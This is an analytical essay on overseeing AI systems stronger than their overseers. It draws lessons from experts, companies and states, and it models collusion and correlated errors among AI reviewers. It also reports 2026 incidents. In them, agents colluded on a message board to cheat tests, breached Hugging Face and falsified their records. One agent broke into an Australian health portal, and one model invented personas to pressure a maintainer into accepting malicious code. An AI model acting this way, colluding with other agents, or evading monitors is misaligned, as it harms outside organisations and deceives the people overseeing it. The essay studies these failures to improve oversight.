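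Experts are also much easier to control because they have knowledge without force. A central bank has no troops, and a patient can leave a doctor's office. Armies have force but usually need civil servants, engineers and taxpayers to run a country. So a weaker party can control experts by keeping control of force, and can make a coup less attractive by keeping some of the knowledge that government requires. A superintelligence might have both knowledge and force, and no human case shows how to control an agent like that.

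### Companies and states

Some writers reply that people already live with superhuman agents. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that modern states and corporations are artificial agents that people built to do what individuals could not. They can outlive their members, carry debts across generations and act on a scale no person can match. In his account, people began handing power to these agents centuries before computers existed.

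In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly takes up the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs". He says people have given corporations the overriding goal of increasing profit, which leads fossil fuel companies to deny climate change and food companies to encourage obesity. Executives and boards are nominally in control, but companies pay them in stock options, which gives them the same goal as the company they are supposed to restrain.

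One of his examples also shows how rival experts can fail. Purdue Pharma lobbied regulators to limit the warnings planned for doctors who prescribed the painkiller OxyContin, and marketed the drug as non-addictive. A second opinion gave patients little protection when the company had misled both doctors.

O'Reilly recommends that governments register powerful AI models and require regular disclosures and audits, as they do for public companies. He also expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the companies that build them. His worry about how companies will use AI is reasonable, but it assumes that developers can give a system the objective they want.

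The English East India Company was harder to control than most modern firms. By the early 1800s it ruled much of India and had an army of around 200,000. Parliament still controlled it to some extent through inquiries, new laws and the periodic renewal of its charter, and the British government took over its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion. The company could not easily turn its army on Parliament because its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where courts could reach them, and because it depended on British trade and the Royal Navy. Whether Parliament's control counts as a success depends on whom the company was supposed to serve. Indians had far less control over it, and perhaps millions of them died in the Bengal famine of 1770 while it was collecting the region's taxes.

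Companies and states are superhuman in size and endurance, but they rely on human minds. Each part of a plan has to be understood by someone, who can then leak it, refuse to help, or leave. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that showed how officials had misled the public. In 2021 Frances Haugen copied thousands of Facebook's internal documents and gave them to regulators and journalists. Most employees never do this, and organisations punish many of those who do, but managers have to allow for the possibility, as rulers do with their soldiers.

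Unlike a company or a state, an AI system has no staff with families, consciences and other job offers. Its copies might disagree with one another, but nobody can assume that any would side with people. The long experience of controlling companies and states therefore supports optimism about AI only while people still do enough of the work to be able to disrupt it.

### How oversight changes with the gap

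Historical cases cannot show how control changes as the stronger party's lead in intelligence grows, because no army or company has been far more intelligent than everyone else. Researchers could test part of this by rerunning the oversight games described earlier, giving the overseer a developer's powers one at a time, and measuring how large a gap each power makes up for.

In chess, a weaker player can start with an extra piece. If the piece is worth 400 rating points, the player has an even chance against an opponent rated 400 points higher, but that chance falls quickly as the gap grows. The table uses the Elo formula from chess to compare a fixed advantage with one that grows with the gap.

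| Gap in ability | Overseer's success with no advantage | With an advantage worth 400 points | With an advantage worth three quarters of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 9% | 50% | 36% |
| 800 points | 1% | 9% | 24% |
| 1,200 points | 0.1% | 1% | 15% |

If people's advantages were fixed, Aguirre would be right that they could only delay losing control. If the advantages grew as fast as the gap in capability, overseers' rate of success would stay the same however capable the systems became, which is what supporters of scalable oversight need. An advantage could grow if, for example, each generation of AI gave overseers better tools for inspecting the next. A hardware switch is more likely to be a fixed advantage, since it doesn't improve when the system does.

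Other experiments could test the explanations from human cases. Researchers could train models to accept correction from one authority, replace that authority through a legitimate procedure, and measure how often the models obey the successor. They could also vary how much more a model knows than its overseer while keeping its abilities and permissions the same. If McMahon and Slantchev's explanation applies to AI, misconduct should increase as this difference in knowledge grows. Developers might then improve safety more by telling overseers what the system knows than by making the system weaker.

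## Whether AI systems can check one another

People too weak to restrain a superintelligence themselves might get other AI systems to do it, much as Madison set officials against one another. Suppose the delivery company has one AI system write its contracts and five others look for faults in them. As in a debate, the managers only have to judge the faults the reviewers point out.

### Dividing the work

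Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could get reliable answers from AI systems even if they couldn't trust any one of them. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument and describes how an organisation might use it. Some systems compete to propose plans and others compete to find problems with them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry it out in small steps, and others monitor the work and report to people.

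*AgentCity* (2026) follows Madison more literally. In its design, AI agents write the rules for particular tasks, software carries them out, and a branch run by people judges both. Each branch sees different information, and the agents have no say in the rules people use to evaluate them.

AI systems can check one another only if they have different interests, so that one gains by reporting what another would hide. They also need different weaknesses, so that one catches what another misses, and they must not gain more by colluding than by reporting.

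Madison could assume that officials would want to protect their own power. Developers have to create a similar incentive in training, for example by rewarding an AI reviewer for each fault it exposes. But that reward also encourages false alarms. If five reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of sound contracts, independently of one another, about 23% of sound contracts will receive at least one false alarm. Developers therefore have to penalise false alarms without discouraging reports of real faults.

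### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose each of the five reviewers misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to all five for a shared reason, such as an error in a legal textbook they all learned from. Each reviewer still misses 10% of faults overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the faults outside the blind spot. The share that all five miss is

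0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ ≈ 0.05.

About 5% of faults now get past all of them, some 5,000 times as many as before. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness.

| Number of reviewers | Faults that all miss if they err independently | Faults that all miss with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 19 |
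| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

A company that tested its reviewers one at a time would not notice their shared blind spot, because each misses 10% of faults with or without it. Adding reviewers after the second would catch almost no more faults, but shrinking the blind spot from 5% to 1% would cut the faults that all five miss by about four fifths.

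### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate of agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

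Models can be expected to share more errors than they would by choosing answers at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong are mostly the ones with tempting wrong answers. Whatever the reason, a company that relied on such models to check one another would risk missing the errors they share.

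Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, so applying to other firms did much less to make up for a bad rating.

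Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they did so on 91%, they would score 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues' full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

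Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to questions from a set of 8,707. The judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers caution that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and didn't establish what caused the judges' bias.

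Two studies from 2026 tested whether panels of models do better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, or 5.1%, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes,

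*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

More recent models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. But the original three models alone were more accurate than this mixed panel,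 by 93.3% to 91.5%, so a more diverse panel is not always more accurate.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose two judges each agree with the key on 92% of questions, and the key is wrong on 4% of questions, all of which both judges get right. The judges would seem to err together about 6.5 times as often as chance predicts, even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the key made little difference to their results for a panel of weaker models, but they accept that systematic errors could distort the estimate. The true overlap among leading models is therefore uncertain. A bad key seems unlikely to explain all of it, though, because Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer.

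### When silence pays

Reviewers that notice different faults might still agree to keep quiet about them. Drexler argues that designers can make this difficult by using many different systems and limiting how freely and how often they communicate, especially if a single report is enough to expose the scheme.

A simple model shows why numbers might help. Suppose a reviewer gets *R* for reporting a fault. If nobody reports it, each reviewer gets *B*, and a failed cover-up brings nothing. If each of the others stays silent with probability *s*, silence pays for one of *n* reviewers when

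*s*ⁿ⁻¹ × *B* > *R*.

Let *B* be 100, *R* be 10 and *s* be 0.9. With five reviewers, silence is worth about 66, so a reviewer does better by staying silent. With 30 reviewers, it is worth less than 5, so reporting is the better choice.

This protection depends on the reviewers deciding independently. Thirty copies of one model in the same situation will probably all make the same choice, so silence would be worth about 90 however many copies there were. The protection also depends on how much the reviewers would gain from a takeover. If a successful one were worth a million to each reviewer, people would need more than 100 independent reviewers to make silence unprofitable.

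Critics of the proposal argue that superintelligent systems might cooperate against people without communicating, if each could predict how the others reason and work out that they would all do better by cooperating. Drexler would make such predictions harder by limiting what each system knows about its circumstances. Nobody has proved that this would work on a system much cleverer than its designers. His approach is more plausible for systems that have no memory and each answer one narrow question than for agents that can exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

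*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives a way to calculate how many colluders an arrangement can withstand. An arrangement has *k-oversight* if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome, and it needs (*k* + 1)-oversight to withstand *k* colluders. For example, if a large payment needs the approval of three AI systems, two colluding systems cannot make it alone. But three copies of one model would count as three agents, even if the same argument could persuade them all.

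Having reviewers check one another in a chain is riskier. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) assumes that monitors have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a deal to avoid punishment, as when an inspector takes a bribe. Under these assumptions, monitoring fails unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. This result is a reason to have each AI reviewer report separately to people, and to train reviewers to be honest as well as rewarding them for finding faults.

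*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes other safeguards borrowed from human institutions. It recommends that the team training the agents not set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that developers regularly change which models work together. Experiments in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) suggest that changing partners is not enough. Agents that had begun accepting one another's faulty work kept doing so after researchers removed the incentive. Replacing an agent while the incentive remained did not stop the behavior, because the others continued and the newcomer joined in.

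The collusion ended when the researchers removed its original cause by telling the agents they could send complete records of their work. The agents then accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Each agent's record of past dealings had helped sustain the collusion, which supports Drexler's advice to have reviewers treat every problem as new. These were small experiments on checking code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says researchers still need to find out which safety proposals are most vulnerable to collusion.

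### Juries, auditors and planted faults

Human reviewers share weaknesses too. In 1985 and 1987, two North Carolina juries convicted Ronald Cotton of rape after victims mistakenly identified him, and DNA evidence cleared him in 1995. Adding jurors would have done little to help him, because they would all have heard the same mistaken evidence. Auditors also share interests, since companies usually pay for their own audits. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the main credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed. The agencies relied on similar assumptions about house prices, and the firms selling the investments paid for the ratings.

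Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favours people, because the study defined the right answer as the one most people gave. Kohli recommends caution when a panel is worth fewer independent votes than half its size, but the human panels fell below that threshold on two of the three sets of questions. Human institutions therefore manage with reviewers who are far from independent, though these institutions usually deal with mistakes that society can survive.

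Developers have ways to improve AI reviewers that courts and audit firms lack. They can train reviewers on different material and reward them more for finding faults that the others missed. The evidence so far suggests that superficial differences are not enough. Hossain and colleagues found that AI judges from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company.

Developers can also plant faults in the work and count how many each reviewer finds. Because they know where the faults are, they don't have to rely on an answer key that may be wrong. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans, but developers can test an AI reviewer far more often than a human screener and retrain it on whatever it missed.

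Planted faults also give a reviewer a reason to do its job. The economist David Rahman proposed a contract that makes a monitor responsible for monitoring, even when watching takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor sees (*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, 2012). If half the faults an AI reviewer finds are planted, it has an even chance of being caught and retrained each time it hides one. This works only if the reviewer can't tell planted faults from real ones.

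### How to tell whether reviewers are independent enough

Suppose developers plant 3,000 faults and each of five reviewers misses 300. If the reviewers make independent errors, any two of them should both miss about 30 faults, and all five should almost never miss the same one. If they share the 5% blind spot, any two would both miss about 158, and all five would miss about 150. Developers could easily tell the two cases apart with a test of this size.

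If five AI systems checked 3,000 planted faults and never all missed the same one, developers could be 95% confident only that the true rate of shared misses was below about one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 planted faults, again with no shared misses. A delivery company might accept the weaker result for its contracts, but it would be far too weak for a system whose first serious failure could be permanent.

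Developers should count how often judges fail together, because an average correlation can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that more of the errors came from a group of judges with a shared bias. The panel's average correlation dropped from 0.22 to 0.07 and its effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

The most convincing test would use faults devised by outsiders, of kinds absent from every reviewer's training. To pass, the five reviewers would have to miss the same faults no more often than expected from their separate error rates, even among the hardest faults. Developers would have to repeat the test with each generation of models, since more capable models have tended to share more errors. They should also look for real faults discovered only after every reviewer had approved the work, because those might reveal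 a blind spot that nobody had thought to test.

A further test would give the reviewers a reason to hide faults. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes running matched groups of AI agents under different rules to see which institutions work. Developers could give the same models the same faults to find, but let only some groups communicate or benefit from hiding them. If those groups reported fewer faults than the others, a blind spot from training could not explain the difference, and developers would have reason to suspect collusion.

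## How AI systems have behaved under human supervision

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents colluded to cheat on a test. No researcher had arranged the collusion. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into flawed software, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both published reports on 26 August, which together give an unusually detailed public account of the incident.

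### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, the behaviour began during training in May, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. An internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test called ExploitGym and to the agents' improvised message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

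After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, but its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

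OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted on a message board asking for help with a task it couldn't solve. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and eventually about 1,200 sent over 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

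Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an unexpected outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Three days later it disclosed the attack and said it had told the police, though it didn't yet know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the two events. Hugging Face had noticed the attack at least a week before OpenAI did. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

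### Why the agents did it

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had tasks that seem impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce passing answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

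The agents greatly overestimated the chance of detection, and they responded by trying to hide their cheating. This complicates the case for deterrence, because a high chance of detection discourages someone who would rather stop than hide their actions, but OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task.

Agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. At least one agent refused. In its reasoning, quoted in the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, it called another agent's activity malicious.

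Some agents also falsified the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. All the cases they found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the monitors read a different record.

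Training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but found it, copied it and earned a reward. In one of the training runs used to produce the main model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that were out of bounds. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones became much more common. These findings fit Christiano's account of how training can reinforce cheating, although they come from the company that did the training.

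The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and questions they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read it. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. A commenter on LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and independence that US authorities have when they investigate plane crashes.

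### The Medicare portal

A single OpenAI agent had done something similar on a smaller scale. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines in Australia. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it failed to get non-public data from one health body, then broke into an old statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It copied aggregate health statistics and some internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor".

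OpenAI took 30 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity. The company told the government on 10 September, in an email to an address that members of the public use to report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament in November, shows that staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

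An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal went unnoticed for 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for another 30 days before telling anyone in the government, and officials took nine more to tell the prime minister's office. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay. The government's own systems also failed to detect the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

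Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways, and that this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours. That would be a great improvement, but it is the company's own account of one case. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts inside the companies to report incidents, and in November the government agreed to make such reports compulsory.

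Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost track of its agents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the committee that the company later searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs for attacks on Australian sites and found none.

### AISI's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that July. It had given seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. To test the limits of their abilities, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and actions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, some aimed at real people and organisations.

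| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American reports that this was the clearest example AISI had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

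The table is not a reliable ranking of the models. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine Mythos runs were not nine separate decisions to misbehave. The five other models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of five has a 13% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

In several runs, an error in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary.

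In a later, fully simulated test, AISI gave models the opportunity to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Because the models were tested without their usual safeguards, these figures don't show how often the versions customers use would do the same.

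### When a model suspects a test

Astra may have behaved differently in the simulation if it recognised that nothing there was real. *Test awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It is usually a reason to distrust good results, since a model might behave well only because it suspects someone is watching. But it can also exaggerate bad results, as when a model attacks a target it thinks is fictional.

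Let *w* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *t* its rate of misconduct in those runs, and *r* its rate when it believes the situation is real. The rate researchers observe is

*w* × *t* + (1 − *w*) × *r*.

Suppose researchers observe misconduct in 2% of test runs, and the model recognises that it is being tested in 80% of them. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, all the misconduct comes from the other 20% of runs, so its misconduct rate in situations it believes are real must be 10%. If it misbehaves only when it thinks the situation is fictional, that rate is zero. The observed 2% fits both cases, so researchers have to find out what the model believed in each run.

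AISI's technical report, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model realised that it was acting against real people, and AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. The Medicare breach took place on a live government website, but that doesn't show whether the agent believed the site was real.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The best evidence about what a model believed often comes from the reasoning it writes out as it works. *Monitorability*, or how well someone reading that reasoning can tell what the model is doing, was high in the Hugging Face incident. Agents wrote openly about cheating and falsifying their records, and did not seem to be trying to disguise the reasoning itself. A monitor that read it at the time could have raised the alarm, but OpenAI had concentrated such monitoring on its internal coding agents. OpenAI now aims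 to monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying.

OpenAI has also found that Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. This matters even if newer models misbehave less. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 10 out of 1,000 runs and a monitor catches nine of them. If a newer model misbehaves in six out of 1,000 and the monitor catches three, the company would record fewer incidents, but the number it misses would rise from one to three.

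### Evidence that supervision can work

Most runs stayed within bounds, including 112 of the 122 in AISI's first test. Only a small minority of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents joined the message board, but most of those on the board when the attack took off took part in it. So much of the good behaviour may have come from agents that were never exposed to the temptation to misbehave.

People also stopped these incidents before they did much damage. Hugging Face expelled the agents, a maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of its alert. Society has so far survived these failures and learned from them.

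Ordinary safeguards also seem to make a large difference. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models use, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run the company tried. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it designed them after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

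In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a developer can find this kind of fault before release and hold back a product because of it. It also shows that the fault persisted two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

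Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low for Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month it released the model. The company knows the model better than any outsider does, but it was judging its own product. Its rating is also a judgment about how likely serious harm is, so a model could often bend its instructions in small ways and still deserve a low rating.

### How this compares with human misconduct

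Detection is in some ways much easier with AI. Police investigating 700 human conspirators would have to rely on confessions and whatever evidence the conspirators had failed to destroy, whereas Wijk and colleagues could read most of what the agents had written to one another, as well as the reasoning behind it. But such records only help if someone reads them in time, and nobody did.

| Case | Agents went out of bounds | Their operators found out | Who noticed first |
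|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 54 days later | OpenAI, reviewing past activity |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Nine days later | Hugging Face |
| AISI's first test | 25 July | Three days later | AISI's security monitoring |

The motives are less familiar, because these agents were pursuing a score or an answer, while a driver who steals a parcel wants to keep what is in it. Some agents risked their own scores so that others could learn more about the scorer, after agents acting as recruiters pressed them to volunteer. Agents that give up their own reward for the group would be harder to turn against one another than the self-interested reviewers in the earlier model of collusion. But many of the volunteers were near the end of their run or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

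Punishment also works differently for AI systems than for people. Hugging Face reported the attack as it would have reported one by a person, but its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. In Australia, police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the breach seems to have broken no current law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government is considering a new offence for companies that fail to prevent such conduct. This would give the company a reason to be careful, but it would affect the model only through what the company did to it.

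OpenAI shut down the model, stopped work on others derived from it, and locked away its files. No state could imprison 700 conspirators and everyone who resembled them within two weeks. But a model learns nothing from being stored, and its confinement will deter later models only if they have information about it and take it into account.

These differences make it misleading to compare rates of misconduct. Suppose 100 drivers each deliver 5,000 parcels a year, and two of them steal one parcel each. Then 2% of drivers are thieves, but only four deliveries in a million end in theft. For an AI system, it isn't clear which kind of rate to use. The attack on Hugging Face might count as 700 offenders, as two models, or as one incident among the billions of runs that OpenAI later reviewed. Researchers had also chosen hard tasks and removed safeguards to see what the models could do. Employers don't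 usually measure honesty by giving staff impossible tasks and leaving money unsecured. Crime statistics also omit most unreported crimes.

### A fixable fault or a trend

Comparing models with one another under the same conditions would be more useful. If a few broken tasks and badly chosen rewards caused the misconduct, developers should be able to stop it by fixing them. If it comes from making agents more capable and persistent, it should return in new forms after each fix. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedies address the cause. The August investigation did not cover those questions.

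Researchers should count attempts separately from successes. Astra completed the simulated attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, but this doesn't show that Astra was more inclined to attack. Both models would have the same rates if they had each tried in 30% of runs, with Astra succeeding almost every time and Sol about one time in five. The danger would have grown either way, but more attempts would point to a problem with what training teaches models to pursue, while more successes from the same number of attempts would mean that an old problem had become more harmful.

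Another test is to give the same models solvable versions of the tasks they cheated on. If the misconduct disappears, the tasks were largely the cause, though AISI's results already suggest that some would remain. Developers could also train two otherwise identical models, one with the rewarded cheating removed from its training, and then give both new opportunities to cheat. If the change reduced cheating only in familiar situations, it would have worked as a patch for particular reward hacks. OpenAI says it has "patched" the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed.

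Incident counts need to be adjusted for the share of incidents that monitors catch. If a company records 10 incidents one year and 30 the next, but its monitors improved from catching 20% of incidents to catching 90%, the true number fell from about 50 to about 33. Developers can estimate the catch rate by planting incidents, just as they can plant faults to test AI reviewers. They can also run new monitors over old records to make the years comparable.

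They would also need far more runs. AISI's 122 runs included ten bad ones. If a repair changed nothing and the runs were independent, a repeat of the test would still have about a 6% chance of producing five or fewer. Thousands of runs on each new model, by the same outside body and with safeguards both on and off, would give a much clearer answer. The most worrying result would be if attempts on solvable tasks kept becoming more frequent while monitors caught a smaller share of them. If attempts stayed rare across generations of models, even when the models faced temptations the developers had not trained against, the events of 2026 would look more like the early accidents of a new industry.
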